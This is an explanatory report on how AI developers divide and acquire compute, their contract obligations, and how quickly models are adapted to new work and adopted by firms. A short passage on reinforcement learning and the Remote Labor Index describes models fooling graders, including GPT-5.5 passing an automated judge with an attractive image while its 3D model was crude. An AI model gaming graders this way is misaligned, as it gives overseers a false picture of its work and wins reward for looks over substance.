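Anthropic divided its compute this way while customers, according to its S-1, consistently wanted more than it had available. If it had moved half of the training, research and internal share to customers, serving would have more than doubled, from 27% to 60% of the total. Some of that compute may have been unsuitable for serving customers, and some of the internal use was already inference for Anthropic's own staff. Even so, the company probably had a large reserve that it could have moved to customers, and it chose to use most of it to develop better models.

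It left compute in research even while its service was unreliable. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* (2026) reports that Claude's API, which businesses use to connect their own software to the model, was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April 2026, which means nearly 23 hours of downtime. At the 99.99% that established cloud providers typically maintain, it would have been down for 13 minutes. A shortage of compute may not have caused every outage, and the Microsoft incidents show how many other things can fail. But some business customers moved to competitors, so leaving compute in research had a commercial cost.

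Anthropic also tried to change when people used Claude. In late March it adjusted its limits on how much customers could use in one session, and for a time it doubled their allowance outside peak hours. Shifting use to quieter hours can relieve a shortage without reassigning any chips, but Anthropic was also running training jobs on its inference chips during those hours. If customers fill them, less time is left for training.

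When demand exceeds its long-term supply, Anthropic also buys compute at short notice, at a higher price. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes an updated version of the prospectus that puts short-term compute at $5.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about half of that quarter's compute expense. A company that could freely move chips from research to customers would have less need to buy this way. Anthropic was evidently willing to pay a premium to expand its services while keeping its research going.

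New purchases of computing power also leave open how it will be divided between training, research and customers. When Anthropic (2026) announced a large agreement with Google and Broadcom, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the capacity would serve a growing number of customers and support the development of frontier models. For the data centres it is now arranging for its own use, Anthropic secures the buildings and power early but delays committing to particular chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". A building can house several kinds of chip, but once the company has leased thousands of one kind, it has to find work that suits them.

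### The closure of Sora

By mid-April 2026, OpenAI had announced that it would shut down Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free compute for coding and business products built on a new model codenamed Spud. The Decoder reported that the app and website would go offline on 26 April and the API in September.

OpenAI could probably have stopped Sora's video model in minutes, but it planned to keep the API running for more than four months after the app closed. People who make videos for fun can switch to another app fairly easily, but a business that has built a product on the API needs time to replace the model, test the replacement and perhaps renegotiate with its customers. How much compute OpenAI could recover in April depended on how much of Sora's use came through the app, because the compute serving API customers would stay in use until September.

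OpenAI was under pressure to free compute because demand was growing elsewhere in its business. Use of its API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March. That is about 22 trillion tokens a day, more than Denain and colleagues had estimated for all of OpenAI's products together the previous October. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said the company was making difficult decisions about which projects to shelve because it didn't have the compute for them.

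Closing a product is harder to reverse than pausing a training run. OpenAI could reload the video model at any time, but it would have to win back users and persuade businesses to build on it again. Managers therefore have a reason not to close a product until they are confident that the shortage of computing power will last.

### Google's competing claims

Google faces a similar choice. It needs compute for its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and for products such as search, and it also rents compute to outside customers through Google Cloud. In an interview published in October 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that DeepMind's research and model development have first call on the company's compute, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He said Google plans for its other businesses after that, and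 acknowledged that this meant "forgoing short-term revenues", but didn't say how much.

In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*, however, current and former Google employees say they sometimes feel they are losing compute to paying customers. Andrew Dai left Google because he didn't think he could get enough compute to improve how AI models understand images. The two accounts are compatible if DeepMind's priority mostly benefits Gemini, Google's main family of models. A researcher with an unrelated idea may then have to compete for compute with both Gemini and customers.

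Dai also describes how Google hurriedly moved compute to a large training run in 2024, pausing some research projects for about three months. Google could return the chips when the run finished, but some people had already abandoned their projects. Taking compute away from research can therefore cause setbacks that last much longer than the pause, especially for work that depends on one or two people.

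Google Brain, which merged with DeepMind in 2023, allocated compute more flexibly. Each researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where prices rose and fell with demand. Colleagues pooled their credits, and some used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. Such a market lets researchers transfer compute without a manager's approval, but it is poorly suited to a training run that needs a large part of the company's chips for months. Google now concentrates much more of its compute on such runs. It still keeps a pool for individual researchers, which shrinks when a large model is in training.

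Managers can also make exceptions. Anna Goldie, a DeepMind researcher who was planning to leave and found a company, says that Google offered her more compute to stay. The offer suggests that at least some of the scarcity researchers faced came from how Google prioritized its compute.

Google's commitments to customers also limit how freely it can move computing power. Pichai said that the plans for Google Cloud take account of existing commitments, and by mid-2026 the unit had a backlog of $514 billion in contracted work. Anthropic, which rents compute from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, warns in its prospectus that these suppliers are also competitors and could put their own needs first. If Google moved chips to Gemini, another developer could have less compute than it had expected, although contracts limit how much Google can move.

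### Which steps set the pace

Some steps in moving compute take millions of times longer than others, so speeding up the quick ones often makes little difference to the total time.

| Step | Likely time | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a request to another running instance | Less than a second | Spare room on healthy machines |
| Copying a model's weights to free chips | Seconds to minutes | Speed of storage and network |
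| Saving and stopping a training job | Minutes | Size of the checkpoint |
| Starting and testing a new instance | Minutes, or more than a day after a serious error | Correct settings and reliable probes |
| Taking over another company's cluster | About a month for Colossus 1 | Contract and technical preparation |
| Closing a product | Weeks for Sora's app, months for its API | Notice to customers |
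| Building software to manage several kinds of chip | Years for Anthropic | Specialist engineering |

Deciding who gives up compute can take months if managers disagree or are waiting to see whether demand will last, but a company can also settle the question in advance. Anthropic did this when it decided that customers came first during the day and training runs would use the compute in the evening. It could then switch compute back to customers every morning without making the decision again. Pichai's rule about DeepMind similarly settles some of Google's yearly planning in advance, though it doesn't resolve disputes between individual projects.

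The flaw-finding company could prepare in the same way. Before an emergency, it could decide which training job to take chips from, for how long, and who may order the switch. It could also practise the move, which would expose incorrect settings and missing software while nothing depended on it. If it later had to move 1,600 chips, 50 new instances could be sending in reports about ten minutes after the order. The company would need people ready to check those reports by then, either by taking them off other work or by having them on call.

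## How fast can a developer get more computing power?

The ten-minute move from training to inference works only with chips a developer already controls. To get more chips, it can rent ones already running elsewhere, take over capacity a rival built for itself, or order capacity in unfinished data centres. Renting can take days if a supplier has chips to spare. Anthropic's takeover of Colossus 1 took about ten weeks from negotiation to delivery. New construction often takes more than a year.

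Only construction adds to the world's supply of compute. Renting and takeovers move existing chips from one user to another, so they can help one developer quickly but not every developer at once.

### How long new capacity takes

Anthropic's prospectus refers to capacity that the company bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. Individual agreements from 2026 vary widely.

| Capacity | Agreed or disclosed | Delivery date | Wait |
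|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, for Anthropic | May 2026 | June 2026 | About a month |
| SpaceX GPUs, for Google | June 2026 | By 30 September 2026 | Almost four months |
| 401 megawatts of data centre space in Kentucky | July 2026 | Across 2027 and 2028 | About 6 to 29 months |
| Specialised chips reserved by Anthropic | By October 2026 | 2028 to 2031 | About one to five years |

The Kentucky site belongs to the data centre company TeraWulf. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists the site's twenty-year lease among Anthropic's commitments. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* covers the reservations for 2028 to 2031 and Anthropic's warnings about late power connections and shortages of chips and equipment.

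A new data centre needs chips, a building and electricity, and it can't open until all three are ready. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from three manufacturers, so a shortage of memory can delay an order even when the processors are ready.

Electricity is often the hardest part to speed up. J.J. Kardwell, who runs the cloud company Vultr, said in April 2026 that other buyers had already claimed all the power available through the end of the year. In June the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

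SpaceX builds unusually fast. It had 1.7 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of September 2026 and aimed for 2.5 to 3 by the end of December, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. But Musk named power, cooling and electrical equipment as constraints, and by late November the company had not confirmed whether it had met an interim October target.

New computing capacity often arrives later than announced. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, says suppliers have cancelled some projects and built others much smaller than they promised. Another developer, Arcee, lost funding and compute when its partner's data centre fell behind schedule. Both examples come from *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (Hindustan Times, October 2026).

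### The growth of OpenAI's fleet

Despite these delays, leading developers have expanded very quickly. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute at the end of each year as follows.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 0.2 gigawatts |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 0.6 gigawatts |
| 2025 | 1.7 million | 1.9 gigawatts |

Computing power grew about 17-fold in two years, doubling roughly every six months. The exact rate is uncertain because the 2025 figure has a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Electrical power grew less than tenfold over the same period because newer chips do more computing per watt. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of compute to power, the Kentucky site could hold about 370,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as OpenAI's whole fleet in 2024.

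OpenAI added an average of about 113,000 H100-equivalents a month in 2025. Anthropic gained more than 220,000 GPUs by taking over Colossus 1. Even if each GPU counts as only one H100, they would have added about 18% to the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

Much of the capacity that a developer gains in a given year comes from orders it placed earlier, so OpenAI's growth rate doesn't show how quickly the company could respond to a surprise. Events in 2026 tested surge capacity, which is what a developer can add on top of those orders.

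### The shortage of 2026

Demand for coding agents rose much faster in early 2026 than developers had planned. Anthropic's annualised revenue went from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $14 billion in February and $30 billion in April, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Anthropic was far smaller when it bought capacity 12 to 18 months earlier, between October 2024 and April 2025.

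Anthropic couldn't add chips fast enough, so it rationed them. In late March it tightened its usage limits on weekdays between 5 a.m. and 11 a.m. Pacific time. One programmer who had not reached his limit for weeks said he now reached it in about 45 minutes. Outages also became frequent. David Hsu, who runs the software company Retool, moved his company's agent to an OpenAI model even though he preferred Anthropic's.

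Rental prices show that other buyers were also short of chips. According to an index from the data company Ornn, renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then the company's most advanced generation, cost $4.08 an hour in April, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier. Older chips became more expensive too. By October, the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract had risen 60% in a year, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis.

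Suppliers also demanded longer contracts and advance payments. In late 2025, CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, began asking smaller customers to sign for at least three years instead of one. Other suppliers asked for up to 30% of the price in advance. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that rents for computing power in India rose by 20% to 70% over the year, and that growing companies there also signed three-year contracts.

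Longer rental contracts make it much harder to expand for a short time. Suppose the flaw-finding company wants 3,200 Blackwell chips for six weeks. At April's price, they would cost about $13 million. If the supplier insists on a three-year contract at the same hourly price, the company has to commit $343 million, and a 30% deposit would be $103 million. The hardware might be available within days, but few companies could justify renting it on those terms for a single emergency. Even a start-up that needed only 120 GPUs for two months, backed by the investor Y Combinator, couldn't find a suitable contract.

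### Surplus servers in a shortage

By December 2026, some buyers had more compute than they wanted. Brokers told The Information that AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out spare capacity (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). According to a summary in 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？*, one well-known start-up was doing so despite earning tens of millions of dollars a month from its main business, and the price of multi-year contracts had fallen sharply.

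SpaceX also cut its rate for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 per GPU per hour to between $10 and $12, according to a SemiAnalysis report cited by Sen in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. Musk replied that rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, while large clusters suited to training were becoming more expensive (IT之家's *马斯克再谈 SpaceX 算力对外租赁*). SpaceX rents out large clusters, so he has an interest in saying this.

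These reports don't show that the shortage was over. Even $10 an hour is more than twice the Ornn figure for April, though the two prices may cover different chips and terms. Several price indices also stayed fairly stable. 聯合新聞網 notes that the trouble may therefore lie in how companies have distributed compute among themselves, not in weak demand. But it also cites measurements suggesting that total spending on AI had stalled.

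The shortage probably caused some of the surplus. Companies signed for more capacity than they needed because they feared they would be unable to get chips later, and three-year terms kept them paying after their plans changed. Resale can put that capacity back into use fairly quickly, but for training a frontier model, many small clusters in different places are a poor substitute for one large cluster.

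### Why doubling quickly costs more

Economists use adjustment costs to represent the extra expense of expanding in a hurry. A common textbook version makes the cost of adding an amount *I* to an existing stock *K* in one year equal to

*I* + (φ/2) × *I*²/*K*

φ (phi) sets how strongly the speed of expansion raises its cost. Because *I* is squared, adding twice as much compute in a year more than doubles the cost. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and wants 200, and φ is 1. Doubling in one year costs 150. Adding 50 units a year for two years costs about 121 in total, and adding 25 a year for four years costs about 109. This example ignores wear, interest and falling chip prices.

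Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the whole economy, applies adjustment costs to compute and other capital. In the model, a planner chooses how much to spend on chips, research and other investments to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Adjustment costs give the planner a reason to start buying chips earlier and spread out the purchases, rather than wait until more chips are worthwhile and buy them all at once. Users can change how strong these costs are.

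The premium Anthropic pays for short-term compute fits this pattern, but it is only indirect evidence of adjustment costs in GATE's sense. Most of that money passes from one company to another, whereas GATE's adjustment costs use up resources that the economy could have used for something else.

A developer may be unable to get a new grid connection next month at any price, though it can pay another developer for a data centre that already has one. The textbook formula does not account for this limit, since it implies that a buyer who pays enough can always go faster.

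### SpaceX's leases to its rivals

Anthropic gained computing power by leasing Colossus 1, a data centre that Musk's company had built for Grok. According to a Bloomberg account relayed in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), the site was hard to use because of its mixture of chips and delays in communicating with the company's other data centres. Tom Brown of Anthropic visited Musk's offices to negotiate in late March 2026, and Anthropic announced the lease on 6 May.

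The agreement soon expanded to include part of Colossus II, the newer site where SpaceX was training Grok 5. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June while capacity was still arriving. It would get about 325,000 GPUs, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning*. That works out to roughly $5.30 an hour per GPU. After the first three months, either company could end the lease with 90 days' notice.

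Google signed a similar lease in June, agreeing to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 GPUs, or roughly $11.50 an hour each. The price difference may reflect newer chips. Google can cancel or accept fewer chips at a lower fee if SpaceX misses the 30 September delivery deadline, and after 31 December either side can leave with 90 days' notice (Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Secures Multi-Year $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google*). Google called the lease "bridge capacity" for unexpectedly strong demand (Mint's *Elon Musk's SpaceX secures $920 million monthly Google deal*).

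Anthropic meanwhile kept adding to its own agreements. By October they allowed for up to $120.5 billion of spending into 2029, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month after full delivery in December 2026. Anthropic and SpaceX also postponed the date when either could leave. Under the May terms, either company could have given notice from about August, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Under the new terms, neither can give notice until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, so the earliest exits are between April and June 2027.

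Musk said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short lease term so that it could reclaim the chips if its own needs grew. SpaceX told investors that its leases allow "reallocation of the capacity for our own internal initiatives". It could therefore take back hundreds of thousands of GPUs with 90 days' notice and use them for Grok. The notice period is longer than the six weeks of testing in the flaw-finding example, but only the tenant is warned, not regulators or outside testers.

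Taking the chips back would be expensive because SpaceX now earns more than half its revenue from renting out compute (Udinmwen, 2026, *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*). One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue (Business Today, *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*). Total revenue that quarter was $14.58 billion, so this customer paid about $5.0 billion. Anthropic spent the same amount on short-term compute that quarter, which suggests that SpaceX supplied most of it.

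Reports conflict over whether Anthropic will stay with SpaceX. SemiAnalysis reported in late November that Anthropic would not renew a lease on about 50,000 of Nvidia's older H200 chips. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) cites an unconfirmed note from a meeting with analysts, which suggested that the whole arrangement would end by mid-2027. Musk says Anthropic has told him it will probably want another 10 gigawatts, but Anthropic has announced no such order.

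The exit clause lets Anthropic stop paying $3.1 billion a month if demand falls or if it decides to slow down, but it also lets SpaceX withdraw the chips before enough replacements arrive.

### Paying for compute regardless of use

Anthropic has much less freedom under its contracts with the large cloud companies. It must eventually pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as the suppliers deliver, but it can't cancel just because its plans change.

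According to Mint's *Explained*, if Anthropic has spent less than $110 billion under its Amazon contract by April 2036, it must pay the difference, even though it never used those services. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach.

Contracts that require a developer to pay for compute whether or not it uses it weaken the financial case for slowing down. Suppose a developer pays $3 billion a month for compute and decides, for safety reasons, to use a third less. Under a cancellable lease, it can save $1 billion a month once the notice period ends. If it owes the full $3 billion regardless of use, it saves nothing on compute and may also lose revenue.

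Tom's Hardware estimates that five of Anthropic's largest agreements would cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. SpaceX accounts for about $37 billion of that. If Anthropic ended its SpaceX leases, it would still owe about $66 billion a year, compared with revenue of about $46 billion a year at the pace of the second quarter of 2026. The burden in 2026 was lighter than this comparison suggests, because payments build up over several years and revenue was growing fast. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover the remaining $66 billion a year for about two years.

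Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers have no comparable obligation and can leave at any time. If Anthropic delayed a model and customers moved to a competitor, its revenue could fall within months while its largest bills continued for years.

Some of Anthropic's financing also rewards continued growth. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in convertible notes, debt that can become shares, to cover lease payments. The interest rate on the notes rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. A slowdown could therefore make borrowing more expensive just as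 revenue weakened.

None of these terms requires Anthropic to train a more capable model. It could use the chips to serve customers or do safety research instead, and would pay the same amount, so the contracts mostly discourage pauses that would leave chips idle. It might also rent some of the chips to others, where its contracts allow. That would probably be easier with Nvidia GPUs than with TPUs, because fewer companies have the software to use TPUs.

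Anthropic may also find it easier to reduce its future growth than its current spending. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of its commitments depend on other companies' financing, facilities or approvals, or carry termination rights, and only about $4.3 billion of that falls before October 2027. Some of these projects may never go ahead, and new legal limits on data centres could stop others. But Anthropic can't count on either to release it from a contract when it wants to slow down.

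## How fast can a trained model be put to a new kind of work?

A developer that must pay for its chips even when they are idle has good reason to find new work for its models. Preparing a model for that work can take anywhere from minutes to months, depending on how much the work differs from what the model can already do. The organisation that wants the work done often needs even longer, because it has to give the model access to its data, decide who is responsible for mistakes and find people to check the results.

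### Five ways to adapt a model

Engineers usually try the quickest methods first and train the model further only if those fall short. The times below are rough estimates for a skilled team that already has the model, the data and permission to use them.

| Method | What changes | Rough time | Slowest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The text the model reads before each task | Minutes to a day | Trying them on sample cases |
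| Tools and documents | What the model can look up and do | Hours to a few weeks | Connecting other systems |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | Days to a few weeks | Collecting good examples |
| Further training on examples | Most or all of the model's weights | A week to two months | Collecting many more examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Some or all of the weights | Weeks to many months | Building realistic tasks and a reliable grader |

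Instructions work because a model uses its context, all the text available to it, each time it writes a token. The flaw-finding company might write a page explaining which flaws matter, with a few worked examples. It can undo the change by deleting the page. But the model has to process the page again for each task, and instructions can't supply a skill that its training left out.

To add a tool, engineers write a short description of what it does and what inputs it needs. The model writes a request in the right format, and the scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the context. A search program can add passages from documents too, choosing those most relevant to the task, so the model can use a company's manuals without having trained on them. An engineer might connect one tool in an afternoon, but connecting a bank's old record systems could take weeks.

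An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while leaving the original ones alone. In a common kind, called low-rank adaptation, they take a large table of weights *W* and add the product of two thin tables, so that the model uses

*W* + *BA*

An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix *W* holds about 67 million weights. If *B* is 8,192 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 8,192, together they hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. Engineers can therefore train an adapter with much less memory, and one copy of the original model can work with several adapters. The company could remove its flaw-finding adapter in seconds. Adapters are better at adjusting abilities the model already has than at adding a large body of new knowledge.

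Engineers can also train all the weights on examples of the new work, and the computing often takes less time than producing the examples. Suppose the company has 10,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each. At 6*N* operations per token, one pass through them with a 200-billion-weight model takes 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. A group of 64 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed could do that in about eight minutes. Security specialists who wrote four examples an hour would need 2,500 hours to write all 10,000. Producing examples is also slow in robotics. An engineer interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* says a person steers a robot through a new task hundreds of times before anyone trains a model on the recordings.

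In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead of finished examples. Engineers build an environment, such as a set of programs with known flaws, and a grader that scores each attempt. The model might make eight attempts to find the flaw in one program. If two attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Training makes the choices in the two successful attempts more likely, in proportion to the 0.75 by which they beat the average, and the choices in the others slightly less likely. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from that program, so engineers need tasks that it can already do sometimes. They also need a grader that the model can't fool.

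AI agents may be able to speed up some of this work. In experiments reported in *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties*, a team of eight coding agents trained a robot to 99% success on a standard pushing task in two hours. Four agents took three hours, and one took nearly five. Eight agents were only about two and a half times as fast as one, partly because larger teams spent more time summarising one another's ideas. The robots often sat idle while the agents read logs or wrote code.

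### Unfamiliar games and robots

These methods matter less if a model can work out a new task for itself. ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this ability. The games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of them. A model's score depends on how far it gets and how many actions it takes compared with a human baseline.

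OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, depending on the harness, the software that connected it to the games. The Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and used compaction, which replaces a long record with a shorter one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs at several levels of reasoning effort.

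| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at the highest setting without it. It also cost less to run, probably because it no longer had to work out each game again at every move. On games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast.

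OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, without retraining the model.

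The harness accounts for only part of Astra's progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's official score of 7.8%, which many reports compared with Astra's 99.9%, came from the Standard harness. On that harness, moving from Sol to Astra added 55 percentage points. Changing Astra's harness added another 37. In this case, better surrounding software added about two-thirds as many points as a new model, and a developer can change software much faster than it can train a model.

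ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone, but notes that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. Success at these games is good evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar system by trying things out, but weaker evidence of how it would do in jobs where the goal is vague or a mistake can't be reversed.

Tests on robots give less clear-cut results, but they also show that the connecting software matters a great deal. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team gave its models several ways to control robots, from setting the forces on individual joints to giving high-level commands to a separate network trained in movement. The models were improving quickly, but their performance depended heavily on the method of control. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports that general-purpose agents could handle objects well enough when a task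 was mostly deliberate planning. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks* reports that another system, CaP-Agent0, matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks using only low-level building blocks. A language model can therefore take on some robot tasks without new training, but usually only after someone has built a way to turn its plans into movement.

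In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, introduced a test of how well models learn a task without being retrained. Each model controls a simulated humanoid robot and practises a task five times. It keeps only the notes and code it wrote, then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

### Paid professional work

GPT-5.5 scores very differently on two tests of professional work. In OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations, graders compare a model's work with a human expert's. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied in 84.9% of comparisons, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. On the Remote Labor Index, human judges accepted only 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects as at least equal to the professional's.

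The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000 in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. That averages about 25 hours and $600 per project. When the test came out in 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, or 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

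The testers gave each agent a full computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other new models had $50. A separate critic agent reviewed the work and sent it back for revision. A company with a less complete setup might get worse results from the same model.

Part of the gap between the two tests comes from how they describe the work. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* notes that GDPval gives detailed specifications, while the freelance briefs often leave things out. An agent has to infer what the client wants. Many of the freelance projects also require it to operate graphical software, which is still difficult for agents. Even these projects are easier to define than most jobs. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both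 tests and a third, APEX-Agents, and concluded that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over a whole digital profession.

On the Remote Labor Index, agents succeeded about as often, or slightly more often, on projects that had taken professionals longer. They failed at some jobs that professionals did quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished some long coding jobs in minutes. A manager therefore can't predict how well a model will handle new work just from how long the work takes a person.

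These projects also show why reinforcement learning is hard to apply to some professional work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human judges on older models. The automated judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, almost three times the share that human judges accepted. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude, and someone had to open the 3D file to see that. A developer that used such a judge for training could reward the model for convincing pictures.

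A new model can also be worse than an older one at some work and better at other work. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, but about 90 points higher on projects that would take people several weeks. Elo is the rating system used in chess. With these gaps, graders comparing the two models' work would be expected to prefer Astra's about 44% of the time on the GDPval tasks and 63% of the time on the longer projects. Astra took about half as many steps as Sol on the GDPval tasks, which may explain some of its lower score there.

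OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes part of the model's progress on workplace tasks to "targeted training for professional environments". On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, OpenAI reports 41.4% for Astra and 18.1% for Sol. Artificial Analysis ran its own version of the test and got 69% and 60%. Astra leads in both, but neither score is much help in estimating how many of a particular business's workflows it could handle.

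### Why organisations take longer

Suppose an insurer wants an agent to assess claims, and a model can already do this well in a trial. The insurer still has to combine records from several systems, including medical information that only certain staff may see. Its lawyers have to settle who pays if the agent wrongly rejects a claim, and its managers have to decide whether the agent may refuse payment or only recommend refusal. The claims staff need to learn what the agent tends to get wrong. If the agent prepares 400 decisions a day and a specialist can properly check 50, the insurer needs eight specialists, or many decisions will go out unchecked.

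Such work helps explain why business surveys show much slower change than model tests. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", but it now asks about "any business function", so earlier figures aren't comparable. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026 and that firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May. By August, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using AI, according to Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*. Because most firms are small, the overall share had probably risen only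 a few percentage points since November.

Firms had earlier predicted their own adoption fairly well. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and actual use in June was in line with this (Federal Reserve, 2026).

The Census figure understates how many people work with AI, because it counts every firm equally regardless of size. Weighting firms by their number of employees raises the figure from 18% to 32%. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50% to 60%. Workers also use AI without a formal decision by their employer. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) puts the share of individuals who used generative AI for work at about 41% in November 2025. But 57% of firms that have adopted AI use it in only three or fewer business functions.

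Agents are spreading mainly in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey report by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share in smaller organisations stayed at 22%. McKinsey received 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. The shares were much lower for any single function: 12% in IT, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing. Respondents described their own organisations, so some may have counted as "scaling" what others would call a large trial.

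### Review of AI-written code

Software companies adopted AI early, and their records show in more detail what happens after staff get the tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer set a public target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other people normally review before merging it into the main version.

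Conditions were unusually good, since the company put no limit on AI use and encouraged experiments, but it still took ten months to approach the target. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Output barely changed when the target was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI, then kept rising with experience, to roughly 1.5 times the earlier level after three months and twice the earlier level after nine. The pull requests also became larger, so the developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

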